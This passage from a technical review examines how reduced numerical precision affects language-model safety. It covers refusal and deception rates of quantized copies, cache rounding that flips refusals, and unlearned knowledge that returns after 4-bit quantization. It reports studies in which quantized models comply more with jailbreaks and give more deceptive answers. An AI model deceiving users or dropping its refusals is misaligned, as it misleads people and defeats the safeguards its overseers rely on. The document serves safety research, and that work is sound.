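A token with p = 0.9 can then count at most 1.23 times and one with p = 0.1 at most 3.07 times. On one model, this varying cap raised average accuracy to 34.78%, compared with 31.40% for a fixed cap of 2. A fixed cap of 1.13, which truncated a similar share of tokens, lowered accuracy from 28.93% before training to 8.88%.

Mixture-of-experts models need a further correction because their routing either selects an expert or skips it. If two experts score 0.3012 and 0.3010 for the last available place, a tiny error can make the generator use one and the trainer the other, which changes the values in every later layer. Higher precision makes this mismatch rarer but can't rule it out. In routing replay, the generator records which experts it chose for each token, and the trainer uses the same ones. This removes the largest differences between the two,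 but ordinary rounding differences within each expert remain.

### Reinforcement learning in FP8

Economic pressure favors coarser formats over FP16. Qiu and colleagues at NVIDIA cite a measurement that generating answers takes about 80% of reinforcement learning time, so their system generates in FP8. After every update, it converts the new weights to the FP8 format E4M3 in blocks of 128 × 128 and sends them to the generator. The embeddings, the normalization layers and the final layer that produces the logits stay in higher precision.

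Generation became 10 to 20% faster for an 8-billion-parameter model and 30 to 50% faster for a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts. On the smaller model, storing only the key-value cache in FP8 made generation 38% faster, and combining both changes made it 44% faster. Accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed close to that of BF16 runs when token weights were capped at 2, but was noticeably lower without this correction. Li and colleagues saw a larger drop on number puzzles. After 40 steps with an FP8 generator, a small model solved 26.4% of them without any correction and 43.2% with capped weights. It solved 46.5%, the same as with a BF16 generator, when the trainer subtracted the mismatch's average effect.

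Qiu and colleagues also tried longer runs. When they trained the mixture of experts in BF16 with an FP8 generator, using larger batches than before, the mismatch rose sharply near step 700 and the run crashed despite the capped weights. Running both programs in FP8 prevented this, even though it made the trainer less precise. This fits Ke and colleagues' finding that agreement between the trainer and generator can matter more than precision.

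The backward pass also limits which FP8 format a developer can use. Qiu and colleagues tried DeepSeek's approach of using E4M3 throughout, and training collapsed after about 500 steps. In one type of expert layer, 5% of the gradient blocks on average contained values outside the format's range, and in the first layer 21% did. The worst blocks lost half of their gradient data. E5M2 has a wider range, and using it for the gradients kept the run stable for all 600 steps. DeepSeek's approach had worked for pretraining but failed in this reinforcement learning run, where the answers and gradients keep changing as the model improves.

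Some developers have trained models at even lower precision. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* reports that training in NVFP4 with an FP8 generator and capped weights came within 2% of the BF16 result.

### From reward to refusals

Nearly all of these reinforcement-learning experiments rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems or number puzzles. Researchers judged each format by the reward, accuracy on similar problems and whether the run collapsed. A developer would easily notice a collapse and discard the model. The more worrying case for safety is a run that finishes normally and produces a model with the expected scores but somewhat different refusals.

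Safety training differs from these experiments in ways that could change the results. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but a human or another model has to judge whether a refusal was appropriate. Many refusals are also short, so they accumulate less mismatch than a 5,000-token proof, which may make safety training more robust. But developers often train a model on reasoning and refusals together, so a distorted update from a long mathematics answer also changes the weights that determine whether the model refuses.

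Corrections leave another gap, which Qi and colleagues call the deployment gap. A correctly weighted update improves the model as the trainer computes it, but customers use the model as serving software computes it, with rounding closer to the generator's. In their experiments, this gap lowered scores. Whether it also reduces refusals has to be measured separately.

The repeated post-training by Chang and colleagues does not show whether the number format used in reinforcement learning changes a model's refusals either, since it involved neither reinforcement learning nor a change of format. Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one pretrained model with the same safety rewards in BF16, FP16 and FP8, with several runs in each format. They would then serve all the resulting models on one numerical setup and compare their refusals prompt by prompt. The differences between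 runs in the same format would serve as the baseline.

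## Safety tests of the same model before and after quantization

The effects of quantizing a finished model are easier to study than those of training in a coarser format. The quantized copy is made from the original's weights, so researchers can give both models the same prompts and attribute any consistent difference to rounding. The results matter to many users because a model on a laptop or phone is usually a 4-bit copy, often made by a third party with a single command. Online providers may also serve quantized copies without disclosing it.

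### Shifts and flips

Suppose that, out of n harmful prompts, the original alone complies with b and the quantized copy alone complies with c. Then

shift in compliance rate = (c − b) / n

share of prompts that flip = (c + b) / n

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters this way, always taking the top-scoring token. One test used 562 harmful requests, each followed by the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, which the model then had to continue. For Qwen2.5-3B, the 4-bit copy alone complied with 68 requests and the original alone with 33. The compliance rate therefore rose by 35/562, or 6.2 percentage points, while 101 prompts, or 18%, flipped. A rough 95% interval for a shift is

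shift ± 1.96 × √((share that flip − shift²) / n)

which here gives 2.8 to 9.7 points.

Quantization can change whether a model complies with many individual prompts while barely changing its overall compliance rate. Kaya also made 8-bit copies, which predicted ordinary text about as well as the originals. Only 7 to 35% of the copies' answers matched the originals' token for token, and the compliance labels changed on 3 to 10% of prompts. These changes went in both directions, and no compliance rate moved by more than 1.2 percentage points. A few prompts on which a quantized copy misbehaves are therefore weak evidence that it refuses less often overall. They still matter to a developer who has fixed a particular jailbreak, because the fix may fail on the quantized copy.

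### What the methods minimize

**Round-to-nearest**, the simplest form of quantization, treats each weight separately. It keeps the error in each weight small and needs no sample text.

**GPTQ and AWQ** try to preserve what each layer computes. Both run a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the model. If X stands for the resulting activations, W for the layer's weights and Ŵ for the rounded weights, the quantity to minimize is

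error = ‖XW − XŴ‖²

GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the error so far. For example, suppose two weights are both 0.34, their inputs are always equal, and the rounding step is 0.1. Round-to-nearest turns both into 0.3, so they add up to 0.6 instead of 0.68. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.3 and adds the missing 0.04 to the second, which becomes 0.38 and rounds to 0.4, for a total of 0.7.

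AWQ finds the inputs with the largest activations, because these magnify any error in the weights they are multiplied by. It scales those weights up before rounding and scales the activations down to match. With a rounding step of 0.1, a weight of 0.34 would round to 0.3, an error of 0.04. If the weight is doubled to 0.68, it rounds to 0.7, which is equivalent to 0.35 once the activation is halved, so the error is only 0.01. This works as long as the doubled weight does not become the largest in its group, which would increase the rounding step.

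**GGUF** is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. In a name such as Q4_K_M, the number is the approximate bits per weight. K marks a family of methods that give each small block of weights its own step size, chosen to keep the error in the weights small. M means that some matrices keep more bits. In Kaya's tests, a Q4_K_M file used about 5 bits per weight, compared with 4.5 for AWQ and GPTQ.

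**Cache quantization** leaves the weights alone and rounds the key-value cache while the model is running.

None of these targets includes refusals. The calibration data is often encyclopedia text, which contains no harmful requests or refusals. The error is also averaged over every position in the text, whereas a refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of the answer. An error large enough to change one of those tokens when two candidates are nearly tied may change nothing in the middle of an encyclopedia article, where one token is often far more likely than the others. Perplexity, the usual check on a quantized model, has the same weakness because it is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a change in a few decisive tokens barely affects it.

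### Copies that answer well but refuse less

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether a developer can skip the safety test when a quantized copy still answers well. The study covers six models of up to about 7 billion parameters, in 51 combinations of model and format (six baselines and 45 coarser copies). Kadadekar measured quality mainly with BERTScore, which compares an answer's meaning with that of a reference answer, and measured refusals by giving the models plainly harmful requests.

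In nine combinations, quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the baseline while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies were among these nine. The refusal rate fell most in Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ, by 68 points, while the quality score rose by 8. Coarser rounding is unlikely to have improved the answers that much, so the score may partly reflect a change in style.

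| Format | Copies tested | Quality held, refusals fell by 10 points or more | Largest change in judged refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.36 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.36 |

The last column uses labels from an automated judge, while the nine cases are based on the refusal measure. By the judge's labels, no Q3_K_S copy moved by as much as 10 points, so the one case in that row depends on which measure is used. The large AWQ and GPTQ losses appear on both measures. The milder GGUF formats (Q8, Q6 and Q5) and Q4_K_M all stayed within 3 points, although Kadadekar's full set of checks rejected one of the six Q4_K_M copies.

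Kadadekar also correlated 36 pairs of quality and safety measures within each model. For every pair, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. A developer therefore can't fix the problem with a stricter quality threshold.

### Why two 4-bit copies can behave differently

In Kaya's second test, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts and began their own answers. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the prompts and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak was also 5.7 percentage points higher, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test.

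Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. Quantization adds a rounding error E, the difference between the quantized and original weights. Kaya tried subtracting E instead, shuffling it, and replacing it with random noise of equal size. The table gives the resulting shifts in compliance, in percentage points, along with those for two other 4-bit methods.

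| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced beginning | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest, 4 bits | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| The same error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six shuffled or random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The effects of the random errors averaged close to zero, but individual errors changed Llama's compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. The direction of the shift therefore depends on the particular errors in a file. Scaling the real error changed behaviour almost proportionally. At half the real error, Llama complied 5.8 points less often, but perplexity rose by only about 0.5%, an increase that a routine check would probably miss.

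The number of bits does not explain the differences between methods either. Q4_K_M quantization barely changed Qwen2.5-3B's compliance, but round-to-nearest quantization at the same 5 bits per weight raised it by 4.1 points.

Kadadekar found that Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate was 23 points lower after AWQ quantization, while Kaya found no significant shift. One study used plain harmful requests and the other used jailbreaks. They may also have tested different weights, since two programs that implement AWQ can produce different files. A safety result for an AWQ model therefore applies only to the specific file tested.

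Other studies also disagree. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs* reports that methods including activation quantization consistently reduced safety across ten models. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantization can weaken or strengthen refusals. According to Kaya, *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) is among the audits that found little change at 4 bits, or more refusals in some models. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) calls the evidence on post-training quantization inconclusive, but finds that earlier studies of quantization-aware training consistently point to a loss of safety.

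### Deception and medical requests

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested whether Qwen3-4B complies with unsafe requests and with requests to deceive, using 300 items per benchmark and another language model as the judge. Under INT4 quantization, the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled rose from 14.67% to 19.00%, and the share of deceptive answers rose from 42.67% to 53.67%.

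We can estimate the uncertainty with the formula for two independent percentages:

difference ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

| | Original | INT4 | Difference (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 42.67% | 53.67% | +11.0 | 3.1 to 18.9 |
| Unsafe requests fulfilled | 14.67% | 19.00% | +4.3 | −1.6 to 10.3 |

Unlike the rise in unsafe answers, the rise in deception is clear. Both copies answered the same prompts, so a paired interval would probably be narrower. For the unsafe requests, it would exclude zero if fewer than about 15% of the answers had changed between safe and unsafe. However, the increase in deception under INT4 was the largest among twelve comparisons, and the largest of many results tends to overstate the true effect. The other formats had smaller effects. AWQ raised deception by 2.7 points and lowered the rate of unsafe answers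 by 3.7.

The INT4 copy followed explicit instructions almost as well as the unquantized model, scoring 82.33% compared with 83.33%. On everyday requests from real users, the success rate fell from 66.00% to 57.67%. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that rounding does the most harm on vaguer tasks, which would also explain why results changed more on the deception items, which were often ambiguous, than on the plainly unsafe requests.

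*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) compared five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in FP16 and after 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ quantization. It reports relative changes, which can make a small change look large. Quantizing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits lowered its refusal rate for harmful medical requests from 37.3% to 30.7%, a relative drop of 17.8%, and its accuracy on a medical entrance exam from 29.7% to 29.2%, a relative drop of 1.7%.

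The exam score is a poor measure of how much ability the model kept, because guessing among four options would give 25%. The comparison is more convincing on a second exam, where the same model scored 59.6% before quantization and 58.9% after. With 450 harmful requests, the formula above gives an interval of about 0.4 to 12.8 percentage points for the drop in the refusal rate, so the drop is probably real but could be small.

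Quantization affected other models differently. Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more often at 4 bits, and 8-bit copies differed little from the originals. A hospital's choice of model matters more than either format, since refusal rates at full precision ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%. The two models with the lowest rates had further medical pretraining but no instruction tuning.

### Rounding the cache

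Operators can round the cache without touching the weights, so a developer who has checked every published weight file may still miss a change. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They measured

flip rate = refusals that turn into compliance / all refusals with a 16-bit cache

This counts flips in one direction only, so it is not a change in the refusal rate.

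With a 4-bit cache, 90.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals flipped, compared with 15.2% of Mistral-7B's and 0.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's (about 4 of 484). Gemma-2-9B barely changed at 3 bits, but 91.8% of its refusals flipped at 2 bits.

The largest figure, for Qwen2.5-7B, is less informative than it looks because any quality check would have caught such a copy. At 6 bits, the model's perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold and its instruction-following score had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%. Mistral-7B is more worrying because its perplexity rose by only 3%. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity was clearly worse at 3 bits, but only 1.7% of its refusals flipped.

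Ordinary serving software can also flip refusals. In vLLM, an 8-bit floating-point cache flipped 30.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals in the E5M2 format and 7.1% in the more precise E4M3 format. A simulated 8-bit integer cache flipped only 0.2%.

Xu and colleagues trace the differences between models to outliers. When all channels of the cache share one step, a channel with very large values can make the small values in the others round to zero. If a model's refusals depend on those other channels, finer steps should rescue them. The team tests this on the layer whose rounding does most harm:

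rescue = 1 − (flip rate with a step per channel / flip rate with one shared step)

The rescue figure was 100% for Gemma-2-9B, and giving each group of 64 channels its own step cut the model's flips at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%. The figure was 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and the same repair hardly helped. Keeping that model's first two layers in 16 bits cut its flips from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. For Mistral-7B, the best repair cut flips only from 15.2% to 7.3%. The rescue figure alone does not determine which repair to use, because the team prescribed finer steps for Yi-1.5-9B at 50.0% and 16-bit layers for Qwen2.5-7B at 54.5%.

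### Looking for the cause inside the model

If researchers knew why some quantized copies refuse less, they might identify those copies without a safety test. One possible explanation is that rounding most affects the neurons behind refusals. In each layer examined, Kadadekar selected the 5% of neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others. But this pattern held across the quantized copies in general, so it doesn't identify the ones that stopped refusing.

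Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations, so a second idea is that quantization blurs that direction. Kadadekar compared the direction before and after quantization and found a cosine similarity above 0.97 for every copy, where 1 means no change. Even if the direction survives, the activations could move less far along it, and Kaya measured this movement. In 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, the activations moved back by 0.80 on Kaya's scale. However, a random error moved them back by 0.66 and the 4-bit format MXFP4 by 0.61, and neither made the model more compliant.

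Kadadekar also probed the model's uncertainty about its first token and its general confidence, but these measures also failed to distinguish the bad copies from the others. This part of the study included only 11 quantized copies, so it could have missed a weak relationship.

General loss of ability is not a good explanation either. MXFP4 harmed text prediction more than any other sound format did in all three of Kaya's models, but it barely changed Qwen2.5-3B's compliance.

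Some apparent losses of safety are losses of coherence. When Agnihotri and colleagues quantized the smaller Qwen3-1.7B to INT4, the share of unsafe requests it seemed to fulfil rose from 56.67% to 77.56%. But the share of its answers that were incoherent also rose, from 3% to 42%. The team counted an answer as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. When asked for an insult, for example, the quantized model produced repetitive text about "insinuations". The judge may have counted many such answers as compliance, although they wouldn't help anyone do harm. Incoherence can't explain the rise in deception in the 4-billion-parameter model, which still followed instructions.

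The most useful warning sign was greater variety in how a copy began its refusals, which tended to appear in copies that had lost many of them. Kadadekar combined four such features into a score that flagged all nine cases and one borderline case while clearing 23 of the 45 copies. The score was fitted to these 45 copies, so it may do worse on others. It also requires answers to harmful prompts, and a developer who has those can simply count the refusals.

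### Adding safety to the target

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, argue that the methods should minimize something else. They see the same flaw behind the return of unlearned knowledge after quantization. Their method compares the quantized model with two references, the finished assistant and the pretrained model it came from:

loss = distance from the assistant − 0.75 × distance from the pretrained model

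Both distances compare probability distributions over the next token. The first uses the assistant's 500 most likely tokens, and the second uses the 500 tokens on which the two references differ most. Minimizing the loss moves the copy towards the assistant and away from the model as it was before safety training.

The team rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, which degrades a model more than rounding the weights alone. The table gives accuracy on SafetyBench.

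| Model | Full precision | Best earlier method | With the safety term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

The safety term recovered about half of the loss on Llama-3.1-8B and about a tenth on Qwen2-7B. The team also tried values other than 0.75 for the factor on Llama-3.1-8B. These gave scores between 58.1 and 59.0, so part of the advantage over 57.5 may come from picking the best setting. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so it measures whether a model recognizes the safer option, not whether it refuses. The method also did best in a separate jailbreak test on Qwen2-7B.

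The calibration data was still 128 passages from Wikipedia, so the loss was never computed on a refusal. Any benefit must come from differences between the two references on ordinary text. Adding harmful requests to the sample might help more, but results from Twagirayezu and Mitra are a reason for caution. When they replaced Wikipedia text with questions from one medical exam, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on that exam fell from 53.1% to 26.9%. The clinical model Med42-8B fell from 56.9% to 26.6% on that exam, while its score on the other exam rose from 26.0% to 56.1%.

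*Q-resafe* (2025) repairs a model after quantization, which requires additional curated data, according to Wee and colleagues. *Q-realign* (2026) uses the quantization step itself to restore refusals that fine-tuning has weakened. It takes under 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer GPU. A repaired copy has new rounding errors, so it needs the same paired test as any other quantized copy.

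### How much depends on the judge

Most of these counts use a language model or a list of keywords to identify refusals. For one of Kadadekar's copies, Mistral-7B in Q4_K_M, the two approaches gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart. A second language model, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of 11,470 labels and changed none of the ten flagged cases. Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 134-137*, on the safety cost of faster inference, found much lower agreement between automated safety classifiers and language-model judges, with a kappa of 0.147, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

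Kaya checked the judge by labelling 800 answers by hand, without knowing which copy of the model had written each one. For Qwen2.5-3B with a forced beginning, the judge found harm in 21.1% of answers and Kaya in 38.3%. Both sets of labels showed a shift in the same direction after quantization, of 6.2 points by the judge's labels and 19.4 points (interval 6.0 to 33.4) by Kaya's. Many answers had reached the 128-token limit just as they began to comply. Kaya counted those as harmful, but the judge often did not.

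### Larger models

Most of the models in these studies have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Xu and colleagues found that a larger Mistral model, with 24 billion parameters, kept its refusals with a 4-bit cache, while the 7-billion-parameter one did not. At 2 bits, however, 98.4% of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's refusals flipped, so larger models can keep their refusals at lower precision but still lose them when precision is low enough.

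Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a result for weight quantization at a much larger scale. Reflection used its own safety suite to test three versions of Beam, its mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters.

| | BF16 | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused or redirected | 88.9% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Harmless requests answered | 81.5% | 81.6% | 82.1% |

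Neither rate changed by more than 0.8 points. The reason may be which parts of the model were quantized, rather than its size. The 4-bit version rounds only the experts and keeps the attention layers and the cache in BF16. The experts hold most of the weights, but the unrounded parts may matter more for refusals. Reflection chose among several 4-bit recipes by how closely they matched the original on long coding sessions, and the calibration data also came mostly from such sessions.

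On sessions held back for testing, the chosen quantized version and the original agreed on the top token at 96.8% of positions. If disagreements occurred independently at each position, about 96% of 100-token answers would contain at least one. The two versions could therefore refuse different requests even if they refused the same number.

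## Unlearned knowledge that returns after quantization

Unlearning means removing specific knowledge from a trained model, such as the text of a copyrighted book or facts that would help someone build a weapon, while keeping everything else. Training a new model without the unwanted data is the most reliable method, but it costs too much for large models, so developers briefly fine-tune the existing one instead. Quantization raises refusal rates in some models and lowers them in others, but its effect on unlearning is more consistent. In several experiments, quantizing an unlearned model to 4 bits restored most of the removed knowledge.

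### How rounding can undo a small change

Most unlearning methods minimize a loss with two parts:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at reproducing the unwanted text. The retain loss rises if the model also gets worse at other text, and α sets the balance between the two losses. The retain loss and a low learning rate both keep the weights near their old values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, note that unlearning benchmarks use peak learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for training Llama 3 8B.

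Suppose the weights in a group lie between −0.7 and 0.7. A 4-bit step is then 0.7/7 = 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. An 8-bit step is 0.7/127, or about 0.0055, so the two values round to 0.320 and 0.342. If 4-bit rounding erases the change in nearly every weight, quantizing the unlearned model produces almost the same weights as quantizing the original model, which still has the knowledge.

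Real weight changes are much smaller than 0.02. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model before and after it unlearned a set of news articles. Unlearning changed the weights by 0.00003 on average and left 83% of them unchanged. When each weight matrix had its own quantization step, 99.94% of the weights had the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning.

The same comparison at 8 bits gives 99.00%, yet 8-bit copies usually stay unlearned, which the simple explanation doesn't easily account for. However, a weight that crosses a rounding boundary moves by a whole step, far more than unlearning moved it. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, an average change of 0.00003 carries about one weight in 180 across a boundary when the step is 0.0055 (8 bits), and one in 3,300 when the step is 0.1 (4 bits). The average change after rounding is the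 same in both cases, but at 4 bits it is concentrated in fewer, larger jumps. These may approximate the original update too crudely to have the same effect, but that is an inference the overlap figures alone can't confirm.

### The first measurements

Zhang and colleagues used MUSE, a benchmark with two collections of text: BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. For each collection, MUSE supplies a 7-billion-parameter model trained on both the text to remove and the text to keep. It also supplies a reference model trained only on the text to keep, which shows what successful unlearning would look like. The team measured four things:

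- **Verbatim copying:** the model sees the start of a passage it should have forgotten, and the score measures how closely its continuation matches the real one.
- **Knowledge to remove:** the model answers questions about the forgotten text, and the score measures overlap with the correct answers.
- **Knowledge to keep:** the same test on the retained text.
- **Privacy leakage:** how much better or worse an attacker can tell that the forgotten text was in the training data than with the reference model. The ideal is zero.

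The experiments covered two unlearning methods, each run alone and with either of two protections for other knowledge. Gradient ascent (GA) reverses ordinary training, so each step makes the unwanted text less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats that text as a bad answer and pushes less hard once the model is unlikely to write it. Of the protections, GDR continues ordinary training on text the model should retain, and KLR penalizes the model when its predictions on that text differ from the original model's.

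With protection, the models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. The 83% appears to be relative to a 4-bit copy of the original model. For example, the verbatim score for GA+KLR on the books was 13.0 at full precision, which is 13% of the original model's 99.8. After quantization it was 75.6, which is 89% of the 85.3 for the original's 4-bit copy.

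The table gives some of the news results, with full precision first and 4 bits second.

| Model | Verbatim copying | Knowledge to remove | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | 55.2 → 48.2 |
| Reference, never saw the articles | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 55.0 → 46.5 |
| GA alone | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 → 16.2 | 0.0 → 25.4 | 0.0 → 27.9 |
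| GA+KLR | 14.1 → 33.8 | 27.1 → 50.9 | 23.1 → 45.8 |
| NPO+GDR | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 | 38.6 → 48.2 |

Gradient ascent (GA) used alone is the only method here whose forgetting survived 4-bit quantization. It survived because the training had damaged the model so badly that it also couldn't answer questions about the text it was supposed to keep.

The last column is the best evidence for the rounding explanation. Quantization normally makes a model slightly worse, as it did with the original and reference models, but it raised the unlearned models' scores on knowledge they were meant to keep, in one case from 23.1 to 45.8. Random damage to the weights would be unlikely to improve a model, but rounding them back to their old values would reverse both the intended forgetting and the unintended harm from unlearning.

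Scores at 8 bits stayed close to those at full precision. At 4 bits, GPTQ and AWQ preserved the unlearning no better than plain rounding, because their general calibration text doesn't favour the unlearned model over the original. A company that removes a book from an open model and tests only the full-precision or 8-bit file may therefore miss that a user's 4-bit copy can still recite it.

### How well the result replicates

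Mishra and Mehreen got much the same result for GA+GDR on the news articles. From 16 bits to 4 bits, the score for verbatim copying rose from 0 to 24.4, and the score for knowledge the model was meant to forget rose from 24.3 to 49.5.

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) describe the same failure in the introduction to *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, but their tables hardly show it. On the books, ordinary GA+KLR reduced verbatim copying to 0, and it stayed at 0 at 4 bits. Zhang and colleagues had seen it rise from 13.0 to 75.6. On the news articles, three of the four protected baselines had full-precision knowledge scores within 12 points of the original model's, and sometimes nearly equal to it, so there was little forgetting for quantization to undo.

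Part of the disagreement probably comes from how each team tuned its training. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) ran several of the same baselines at full precision. Their verbatim score for NPO+KLR on the books was 0.0, compared with 12.4 for Zhang and colleagues and 51.4 for Abitante and colleagues. Evidently, runs of the same method can move the weights by very different amounts, and the size of that change should affect whether rounding brings the knowledge back. Two teams have measured knowledge returning at 4 bits, so the effect is real, but not every unlearned model will show it.

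### Making the forgetting survive

**Larger updates in fewer places.** Quantization can erase small weight changes, so Zhang and colleagues made larger ones by raising the learning rate tenfold, to 0.0001. To limit the damage, their method, SURE, measures how strongly the forget loss depends on each module of the network (such as one attention head) and updates only the top 1 to 10% of modules. On the books dataset, this cut GA+KLR's verbatim score at 4 bits from 75.6 to 16.4, but the score for knowledge the model should keep also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. With GA+GDR, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2, even before quantization. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as very sensitive to its settings.

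**Low-rank updates.** Abitante and colleagues froze the original weights W and trained two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they added before quantizing:

new weights = W + (scale / rank) × B A

Each number in the low-rank matrices B and A affects many weights at once. Restricting the update to low rank also makes it safer to train at a high learning rate, and the scale factor can enlarge the update further. On the books, GA+KLR with low-rank updates scored 0 at both precisions on the knowledge it was meant to remove, and it kept more of the other knowledge at 4 bits (50.3, compared with 44.1 for ordinary training). On the news articles, it barely forgot anything. The experiment can't show that low-rank updates stop removed knowledge from returning after quantization, because it didn't return in the team's ordinary baselines either.

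**A loss that anticipates quantization.** Mishra and Mehreen added a penalty whenever a logit on the forgotten text differs from the original model's by less than a margin:

penalty = average over all logits of max(0, 0.5 − |new logit − old logit|)

The paper argues that a large enough change in the logits requires weight changes large enough to cross rounding boundaries. That does not follow, because many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in a logit. A model could also satisfy the penalty by adding 0.5 to every logit, which leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The abstract reports that the method preserves forgetting at 4 bits, but on the news articles the scores recovered about as much as they did without it.

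**Flatter regions of the loss.** Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, start from a different diagnosis. If rounding changes the weights by E, then

change in loss ≈ g · E + ½ Eᵀ H E

where g is the slope of the loss and H its curvature. The forget loss turned out to be much more sharply curved around the unlearned model than the retain loss, so the same rounding error does more harm to forgetting. Their method finds the weights where the forget loss is most curved relative to the retain loss, about 0.1% of the total. While computing the forget loss, it rounds the rows containing those weights as the quantizer later will, which pushes training towards a flatter region. It also updates only the layers that matter more for forgetting than for retaining.

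Adding random noise as large as the rounding error could distinguish the two diagnoses. The noise should also bring the knowledge back if sharpness is the problem, but it should mostly make the model worse if the problem is that weights return to their old values. Kaya ran this kind of control for refusals, and it would be just as useful here.

**Changed internal representations.** *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the layers that store facts by corrupting a prompt and checking which layer's original activations restore the right answer. It then trains one matrix in each of four such layers to push the activations for the unwanted knowledge away from their original values. To protect other knowledge, it removes most of the part of each update that would change the layer's output on retained text. An update Δw leaves the output for an input x unchanged if x · Δw = 0.

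The next table compares these methods on the news articles, with all models quantized to 4 bits. Where there are two numbers, the first is the same team's result without the remedy. The 4-bit reference model, which never saw the articles, scored 18.5, 36.0 and 46.5.

| Method | Verbatim copying | Knowledge to remove | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURE, on GA+KLR | 33.8 → 19.3 | 50.9 → 34.6 | 45.8 → 32.5 |
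| Wang and colleagues, on GA+KLR | 33.8 → 22.2 | 50.9 → 33.0 | 45.8 → 38.9 |
| Abitante and colleagues, on GA+KLR | 43.4 → 41.7 | 53.2 → 53.7 | 44.2 → 47.8 |
| Mishra and Mehreen, on GA+GDR, lowest recovery | 24.4 → 24.2 | 49.5 → 47.4 | 49.0 → 45.6 |
| Fang and colleagues | 7.9 | 0.4 | 49.1 |

SURE and the flatter-region method bring forgetting close to the reference model's level, but both also remove other knowledge. Fang and colleagues report by far the best numbers. Their score of 0.4 is well below the 36.0 of a model that never read the articles, so their model does worse on these questions than ignorance alone would explain. The comparison is rough, because even the original model's 4-bit verbatim score varied between teams, from 34.2 to 46.4.

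### Hazardous knowledge

Copyrighted text is convenient for testing unlearning, but removing dangerous knowledge matters more for safety. Fang and colleagues tested this with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a broad exam.

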